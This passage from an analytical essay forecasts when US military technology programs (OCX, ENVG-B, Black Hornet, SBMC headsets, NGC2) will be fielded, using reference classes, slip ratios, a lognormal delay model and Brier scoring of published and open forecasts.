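Software programs can be slow too, despite the impression Project Maven can leave. The best example is the Next Generation Operational Control System (OCX), which was supposed to replace the software and ground equipment that control the GPS satellites. Breaking Defense's *Space Force kills OCX GPS ground control system, citing ‘insurmountable’ challenges* (2026) gives 2016 as the original due date. The Pentagon cancelled OCX on April 17, 2026, after more than 13 years of development. If work began in late 2012, the plan allowed about four years, so the slip ratio is more than 3, and the program never reached its goal. That is worse than any soldier program in the table.

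The Space Force puts the cost at $6.27 billion, up from an earlier projection of $3.7 billion. GAO puts it at more than $7 billion, but it converts its figures to fiscal 2025 dollars, so inflation probably accounts for much of the difference between the GAO and Space Force figures.

Raytheon, the contractor, delivered a first part, for launching the newest satellites, in 2017, and the Space Force formally accepted the main system in July 2025. GAO reports that the program office had to approve several waivers before acceptance. It also reports that, according to Pentagon test officials, the system met all but one of its most important requirements. The exception was its ability to correct the drift of the satellites' clocks, which matters because a GPS receiver works out its position from the timing of signals.

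Then the Space Force connected OCX to the real satellites, ground stations and receivers. U.S. Space Force's *USSF terminates program for the Global Positioning System Next Generation Operational Control* (2026) quotes Colonel Stephen Hobbs, who commanded the unit responsible, as saying that testers found problems "across a broad range of capability areas" that would have put existing GPS services at risk. Testers found more defects when they tried functions for the first time, such as moving a satellite in its orbit. After the cancellation, Raytheon's parent company pointed out that it had delivered the system in 2025. That is true, and it is a good reason for forecasters not to count a delivered system as fielded.

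Like Land Warrior, OCX failed at integration. Software doesn't have to be carried or manufactured, but it still has to work with everything it is connected to. Maven was easier to integrate because an analyst could switch it off and go back to watching the video, whereas operators cannot shut down GPS to test OCX.

The Space Force also unintentionally ran something close to a controlled comparison. Because OCX was late, the service spent ten years making small improvements to the old control system. In late 2025 it studied whether to finish OCX or upgrade the old system to do the same job, and found the upgrade much less risky. The same service, working with the same satellites, made more progress through frequent small changes than through one large replacement. The comparison isn't perfect, since the old system still lacks some of what OCX promised, and GAO notes that satellites already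 in orbit can't use some of their most advanced functions as a result.

A forecaster should therefore ask whether a piece of military software can run beside the old system and whether users can survive its mistakes. For decision aids like Maven, the answer to both is usually yes. The software in an autonomous weapon is closer to OCX, even if the program is much smaller.

### A goggle and a pocket drone

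Some soldier equipment arrives roughly when promised. A useful example is the Enhanced Night Vision Goggle-Binocular (ENVG-B), a competitor of IVAS. The Army ordered it from L3 Technologies for about $391 million in October 2018, a month before signing the IVAS agreement with Microsoft. Early in 2019, officials said an armored brigade would get the first goggles before it left for South Korea that autumn. The brigade received them at Fort Riley, Kansas, in September.

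The ENVG-B offered several of the features that IVAS struggled with, including a combined low-light and thermal picture and a wireless link to the rifle's thermal sight. But its low-light picture comes from image-intensifier tubes, which soldiers had used for decades, while IVAS relied on digital cameras. If the ENVG-B's thermal imaging or wireless link fails, the wearer still has ordinary night-vision goggles, whereas a soldier whose IVAS display went blank had no night vision from the device.

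The second item is the Black Hornet, a helicopter drone that weighs about an ounce and lets a squad look over a wall. A Norwegian company developed it, and British troops were using it in Afghanistan by 2013. The US Army ordered nearly $40 million worth in January 2019, with deliveries due to start early that year. Paratroopers of the 82nd Airborne Division were training with it by spring and took it to Afghanistan that summer.

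Neither item had to connect to a new network to be useful, and neither made soldiers give up anything they already relied on. Each did one job that its first users already understood. The Army could also see the finished product, or something close to it, before setting a date. This was never true of Land Warrior or TALOS. Most of the drones in Replicator had the same advantage, and the first of them also arrived quickly.

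These two cases were chosen because they went well, so they are as much a selected sample as the failures are. Both dates also refer only to a first unit, and the Army was still buying ENVG-Bs in the mid-2020s. The choice of starting point also makes them look faster. The Army had issued its first goggles that combined the two kinds of picture about a decade before the binocular version, so the ENVG-B would look much slower if its timeline started with the idea, as Land Warrior's nearly does.

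## How to turn the record into a forecast

A forecaster does better to settle the question and the comparison cases before looking at what is special about the new program. Otherwise, people can pick a precedent that confirms what they already believe, such as the ENVG-B goggle if they expect the Army's next headset to arrive on time, or IVAS if they expect it never to arrive.

### The procedure

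1. Write a question with a closing date, a minimum quantity and a named source that will settle it.
2. Choose a reference class of past programs.
3. Use that class to estimate the chance that the program will ever reach the milestone.
4. Estimate separately how late it will be if it does.
5. Multiply the two, then adjust for specific reasons and write those reasons down.
6. Score the forecast when the date arrives.

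Steps 3 to 5 amount to one formula:

P = s × F(t ÷ m)

Here *s* is the chance that the program ever reaches the milestone, *t* is the number of months from program start to the closing date, and *m* is the number of months in the plan. *F* is the share of successful programs whose slip ratio was at most *t* ÷ *m*. If the plan allows 40 months and the question closes after 60, the program can have a slip ratio of up to 1.5 and still make the date.

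The two estimates have to be separate because an average delay leaves out cancelled programs such as the Robotic Combat Vehicle, which was on schedule until the Army dropped it.

The usual score for a probability forecast is the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the probability given and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A forecaster who always says 50 percent scores 0.25, and one who says 90 percent and is wrong scores 0.81. One score means little, so forecasters average their scores over many questions.

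### Soldier Borne Mission Command

The Army is replacing IVAS with Soldier Borne Mission Command (SBMC), a display meant to give infantry a map, night vision and control of drones without making them sick. DefenseScoop's *Army awards more than $350M in contracts for Soldier Borne Mission Command* (2025) reports that in September 2025 Anduril won $159 million and the startup Rivet $195 million to build competing prototypes. The Congressional Research Service describes the work as an 18-month sprint, which would end around March 2027. In March 2026 the Army added a third company, Elbit America, for $120.5 million, according to Molinelli's *Elbit America awarded contract to develop the Soldier Borne Mission Command system* (2026).

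The prototypes have come more slowly than the word "sprint" suggests. Rivet's contract covers 470 "production representative" devices, according to Road to VR's *U.S. Army Reportedly Taps Anduril & Rivet to Compete*. By mid-October 2026, Rivet had delivered its first 70 prototypes, according to its chief executive in *Startup wants US soldiers to command AI agents through its smart glasses* (Terrill, 2026). That is 15 percent of the devices after about 13 of the 18 months, although Rivet may have planned larger batches for the end.

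The number of systems Anduril has delivered depends on the definition of delivery. In August 2026 its executive Quay Barnett said the company had "already delivered" its phase-one systems, which numbered in the low hundreds, and that Army Rangers had just tested some. The company then corrected the delivery claim, according to DefenseScoop's *Anduril redesigns tech for Army’s Soldier Borne Mission Command program* (2026). Anduril still owned the headsets, and its formal deliveries will be 170 phase-two prototypes. Testing of the prototypes should start in late January or early February 2027. Barnett said the Army might choose a winner and award a production contract in fiscal 2028.

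A forecaster could ask, "Will the US Army issue at least 400 SBMC headsets to one operational battalion, for regular use, by September 30, 2030?" Four hundred is close to the 440 sets that Land Warrior's battalion received. Bloomberg Law's *Anduril-Meta Team, Rivet Win Army Work for New Combat Goggle* (2025) noted that the Army did not disclose how many headsets it would buy, so the forecaster has to choose a number. Headsets in trials, storage or training schools would not count. A renamed program would still count, since the Army called the same effort IVAS Next until March 2025. DOT&E has said it will cover SBMC in future annual reports, so its report for fiscal 2030 can settle the question.

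The Army doesn't seem to have published a fielding date either, so the planned time has to be assumed. If the production award comes in the middle of fiscal 2028 and the first battalion gets its headsets a year later, the same gap the Army planned for the Robotic Combat Vehicle, fielding starts in March 2029, 42 months after the September 2025 awards. The question closes after 60 months, so the headset can have a slip ratio of up to 60 ÷ 42, or 1.43, and still arrive in time. This is generous to the program because it uses the latest schedule. In September 2025 Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, expected the first "scaled delivery" in 2027.

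#### Two reference classes

One candidate class is new electronic equipment that soldiers wear or carry: Land Warrior, FÉLIN, XM25, TALOS and IVAS. Two of the five, FÉLIN and Land Warrior, would eventually have satisfied this question, though Land Warrior only because a battalion kept its sets after the cancellation. Five cases are too few for a reliable percentage, so this estimate uses the rule of succession, a standard correction for small samples that adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. That gives 3 ÷ 7, or 0.43, for *s*.

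The other is the Pentagon's large programs. Of the 409 in the source that Jones and colleagues used, 26 had been terminated, so *s* is about 0.94. That is probably too high, because some of the 74 other programs without a usable date may have delivered nothing.

The forecast needs the distribution of delays as well as their average. Dwyer's median slip ratio of 1.15 and mean of 1.31 determine a lognormal curve, which has a long tail of very late programs. Its spread is √(2 × ln(mean ÷ median)), about 0.51. *F*(*r*) is then the share of a standard normal curve that lies below ln(*r* ÷ median) ÷ 0.51. For the soldier systems, the median is 2.14, the geometric mean of FÉLIN's 1.9 and Land Warrior's 2.4. Two cases are too few to estimate a spread, so the table uses the 0.51 from Dwyer's figures.

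All the probabilities here are illustrative. The last column gives the soldier systems two-thirds of the weight.

| Headsets issued by | Slip ratio allowed | Soldier systems | Large programs | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2029 | 1.0 | 0.43 × 0.07 = 3% | 0.94 × 0.39 = 37% | 14% |
| September 2030 | 1.43 | 0.43 × 0.21 = 9% | 0.94 × 0.66 = 62% | 27% |
| September 2032 | 2.0 | 0.43 × 0.45 = 19% | 0.94 × 0.86 = 81% | 40% |

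The choice of reference class can move the 2030 forecast from 9 percent to 62, and no detail about the headset is likely to change it as much. The soldier systems deserve more weight because SBMC is another attempt at the device that failed in IVAS. They shouldn't get all the weight, though, since they are well known partly because they failed. Adding just the ENVG-B, which came on time, to the soldier systems would raise their forecast from 9 percent to 19.

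#### Adjusting the number

Competition is a reason to raise the forecast, because the Army has two more headsets if one company's fails, whereas IVAS depended on Microsoft alone. The hardware has also become lighter and simpler, with a display that weighs about 110 grams and some functions cut from 21 button presses to two, by Barnett's account.

Night vision is a reason to lower the forecast. Barnett said the phase-one design was not the right one for use at night, and phase two replaces it with a digital display close to the eye. Digital night vision was a main weakness of IVAS, while the ENVG-B kept proven image-intensifier tubes. Luckey says nobody gets sick in Anduril's hardware, but no soldiers' assessments of it are public. In August the company was still waiting for the Army's permission to quote the Rangers.

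If competition adds four points and the night display subtracts six, the forecast is 25 percent. Both adjustments are judgments, and writing them down lets the forecaster find out later which reason was misleading. The Brier score will be 0.56 if the Army meets the terms of the question and 0.06 if it doesn't.

The forecast for a fixed date also has to fall as time passes without success, even if nobody announces bad news. Suppose the Army is still developing the headset in December 2029. The slip ratio has already reached 1.21, so the programs that finished sooner are no longer relevant comparisons. On the large-program curve, the chance that a program that will eventually succeed does so by September 2030 is now (*F*(1.43) − *F*(1.21)) ÷ (1 − *F*(1.21)), or about 27 percent, down from 66 percent.

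### Next Generation Command and Control

Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is the Army's plan to give commanders one shared source of battlefield data, with AI tools and other applications that run on it. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) describes four layers: applications, data, the computers that hold the data, and the radios and satellite links that move it. The Army tentatively aims to put all four in 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032.

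GAO found that the Army had scheduled specific units only through fiscal 2027 and had no cost estimate for the whole effort. The Pentagon agreed to produce a full schedule and a total cost estimate. The audit still contains enough information to check the Army's goal. Army officials said that a year's costs would include fielding two divisions or corps. If the 4th Infantry Division, which received the full prototype in 2026, counts as done, 14 units remain. At two a year, fielding them would take seven years, through fiscal 2033, so the Army would miss its goal by a year even without delays.

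Money looks like a smaller problem than pace. The 4th Infantry Division's equipment cost over $1 billion, so the other 14 units would need at least $14 billion, and more if many are armored. The Army requested about $3.3 billion for the effort in fiscal 2026. Munoz's *Pentagon budget 2027* reports a $3.7 billion request for the next year, including a related network program. Six years at that level would exceed $20 billion, although the Army would have to spend part of it on replacing old radios and on software licenses.

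In October 2026 Anduril won a contract worth up to $1.8 billion over five years (Lawrence 2026, *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*). The Army committed $162.8 million in the base period, 9 percent of the ceiling, to extend the data layer to I Corps, a headquarters that commands four divisions and is oriented to the Pacific. A week later nine companies shared $93.6 million for applications (Ceder 2026, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*). These awards are good evidence for 2027 but weak evidence for 2032, because the Army can stop ordering work at any point before the ceiling and the five years end about a year before the goal.

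A forecasting question about NGC2 should specify the production version. GAO defines fielding as giving a unit new equipment and making sure the unit can operate it, and GAO applies the word to prototypes in this program. The question "Will the Army field NGC2 to a division by 2027?" would therefore resolve yes even if the division received only a prototype.

A more useful question is whether one division will have the full production version of NGC2 by September 30, 2027. The Army has budgeted for this, according to Breaking Defense's *Army plans for division to receive NGC2 production ecosystem in FY27* (2026). The Army started the planning phase for NGC2's software in September 2024, so its plan and the question both allow 36 months, which leaves no room for slippage. The base rate for large programs is 37 percent. But the prototype has already been through a division-level test, and FÉLIN's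 revised schedule proved fairly accurate once Sagem had nearly finished development. A forecast of about 60 percent seems reasonable.

The July 2026 test in the Mojave Desert is a reason not to set the forecast higher. Army leaders called it a success, but the hardware performed so badly in the heat that soldiers cooled it with T-shirts soaked in ice water. The Army had already found that commercial kits in an earlier, simpler version of the network needed strengthening and waterproofing. Land Warrior's commercial parts failed in the field for similar reasons.

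For the full goal, the best reference class is the nine programs with a delivered fraction. None had issued the originally promised quantity by the original date. The rule of succession gives 1 ÷ 11, or 9 percent, and a rate of two units a year lowers that to perhaps 5 percent. A forecaster could consistently give 60 percent to one division in 2027 and 5 percent to fifteen units in 2032. Asking only whether NGC2 is "on track" would not distinguish between these forecasts.

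### Reasons to depart from the record

Supporters of new programs give reasons why the old delays no longer apply. Forecasters can test each reason by asking which step it would shorten and by how many months.

#### Faster AI progress

AI models have become much better since most of these programs began. They now write software well, which should help with integration, the most common technical cause of delay. The Army's testers reported advances in NGC2's AI applications in early 2026, and Barnett thinks wearable devices that use frontier models could do far more than the Army originally asked for.

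No program in the record has both started with such tools and finished, so past delays can't refute this argument. But it applies more to software than to hardware. Better models could bring NGC2's data layer forward, since most of that work is software. They won't stop a computer from overheating in the desert, and they can help only so much with a headset's optics and weight. A forecaster should raise the odds for software and for features that arrive as updates, but leave the date of the first headset roughly unchanged.

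#### The November 2025 reforms

In November 2025 the Pentagon issued an Acquisition Transformation Strategy organized around speed of delivery. It favors flexible requirements and relies on the new portfolio executives. The Army has since merged its soldier equipment and ground vehicle offices. The U.S. Army's *A new force in Army acquisition* says the merger will speed up decisions.

The best evidence that this saves time is McCallum's figure of more than eight months saved on one family of small drones through a lighter safety check. NGC2 is also a reasonable example of flexibility. Anduril and Lockheed Martin built rival versions for nearly a year before the Army chose one, and an open solicitation lets the Army add suppliers without starting again.

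GAO is skeptical because the Pentagon struggled to carry out earlier reforms with the same aim, and programs did not get faster. Staffing is a newer concern. In GAO's 2026 assessment, most programs reported trouble with their acquisition workforce and were not refilling vacant posts. Portfolio executives will need staff to make good decisions quickly.

A forecaster could also count the benefit of the reforms twice. Barnett gave his fiscal 2028 date nine months after the reforms, so it presumably includes any time they save. The reforms should raise the forecast only if they make schedules more reliable, and nobody can know that yet.

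Changing requirements midway can also use up the time saved. The Army started a long-range ground jammer program more than five years ago, found its detailed requirements outdated, and turned to commercial technology. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that production should begin in fiscal 2027.

#### Private capital

Luckey says Anduril spent hundreds of millions of dollars of its own money on the technology behind SBMC before it won the contract. Barnett says Anduril has also built enough factory capacity to make thousands of headsets. Rivet has raised $55 million from investors. By contrast, earlier contractors mostly waited for the Army to pay for development.

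If the factory is ready, the gap between the production award and the first battalion might be six months instead of 12. That would cut the planned time from 42 months to 36, raise the slip ratio allowed by September 2030 to 1.67, and raise the weighted forecast from 27 percent to 33. The adjustment is worth including, but meeting that date would still be less likely than not.

Private money can also make a program look quicker than it was. Luckey said it had taken eight years to reach the point of building the system, and a slip ratio measured from the 2025 contract leaves those years out. A company's investment also doesn't oblige the Army to buy. The Army cancelled the Robotic Combat Vehicle while four companies were competing to build it.

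#### War

War is the strongest of the four arguments because it has the most evidence. A country at war spends more and tolerates flaws. In two years, Ukraine went from thousands of drones a year to three million, and in 2026 the Pentagon sent large numbers of cheap systems to the Middle East during the war with Iran.

The gains from war have gone mostly to cheap products that factories could already make. Even in Ukraine, AI guidance took two to three years to spread. War can also end a program, as the roadside bombs in Iraq helped to end Future Combat Systems. The war with Iran doesn't seem to have sped up SBMC, since in August 2026 its production award was still at least a year away. If the United States entered a long war, a forecaster could reasonably use Ukraine as the reference class for a small drone. For a headset, war should raise the odds of an early trial much more than the odds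 of regular use.

### Published forecasts and their scores

Officials almost never attach a probability to a date, so scoring their announcements requires an assumption. The table treats each one as a forecast with a 90 percent chance of being met, which is roughly how a listener would take such an announcement.

| Forecast | Made in | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots take the Army past one-third unmanned combat vehicles by 2010 | 2003 | No | 0.81 |
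| Maven's algorithms in use by the end of 2017 | 2017 | Yes | 0.01 |
| Thousands of Replicator systems by August 2025 | 2023 | Probably not | 0.81 |
| First unit with the Robotic Combat Vehicle in fiscal 2028 | 2023 | No, cancelled | 0.81 |
| NGC2 prototype for one division within a year | July 2025 | Yes | 0.01 |
| Attack drones in every squad by September 2026 | July 2025 | Probably not | 0.81 |

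The NGC2 forecast comes from Minadeo's *Army hands Anduril $100 million OTA for NGC2 prototype* (2025), and the division tested the system a year later.

The average score is 0.54, much worse than the 0.25 for saying 50 percent every time. If both "probably not" entries turned out to be yes, the average would still be 0.28. With only six cases, a different selection would give a different number, but both successes were a first delivery to one site or one division, while the failures involved large quantities or finished vehicles. A forecaster who gave 80 percent to promises of a first delivery and 20 percent to the rest would have scored 0.04. That rule comes from the same six cases, so it must be tested on new ones before its accuracy can be judged.

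The wording of some SBMC forecasts makes them hard to test. The Army planned to award the prototype contracts in late August 2025, according to Defense Daily's *Army Plans To Award Prototype Deals For IVAS Follow-On Effort*, and the companies announced them in early September, a trivial miss. Defense Daily's *Army Taps Anduril, Rivet For IVAS Follow-On* then reported that the first prototypes were due in seven months, around April 2026. The delivery forecast can't be scored as met or missed, because the Anduril headsets that soldiers had tried by August belonged to the company and Rivet's delivery date isn't public.

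Several more will close soon. The Army aims to link two divisions through NGC2 by the end of 2026, according to Williams (2026) in *Army aims to sync two divisions using next-gen C2 by year's end*. Defense Daily's *Army Taps Elbit America To Join SBMC Development Effort* quotes a company official's promise to deliver and test prototypes in 2026. Elbit America, now called Twenty-Six Defense, showed a headset at a trade show in October, according to Terrill (2026) in *Twenty-Six Defense unveils new soldier-worn tech*, but that doesn't count as delivery. The Army aims to have its first platoons that combine soldiers with robots around fiscal 2027, according to Defense Daily's *Army Aims To Have First Human-Machine Integrated Formation Platoons In FY '27*.

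| Open forecast | Closes | Illustrative probability |
|---|---|---|
| Two divisions linked through NGC2 | December 31, 2026 | 60% |
| Twenty-Six Defense delivers SBMC prototypes and soldiers test them | December 31, 2026 | 70% |
| One division has the full production version of NGC2 | September 30, 2027 | 60% |
| First platoons that combine soldiers and robots, as regular units | September 30, 2027 | 30% |
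| The long-range jammer enters production | September 30, 2027 | 65% |
| Anduril formally delivers at least 200 SBMC headsets | December 31, 2027 | 50% |
| The Army awards an SBMC production contract | September 30, 2028 | 45% |
| NGC2 in 11 divisions and four corps | September 30, 2032 | 5% |

The figure of 200 headsets is an interpretation of Luckey's "hundreds of units" in 2027. Anduril's 170 phase-two prototypes would fall just short, so the answer may depend on how many more the Army orders for testing. The robot platoons get a low probability because the Army cancelled the vehicle meant for them and because another experiment would not meet the "regular units" condition. Readers who disagree with any of these probabilities can record their own now and compare scores later.
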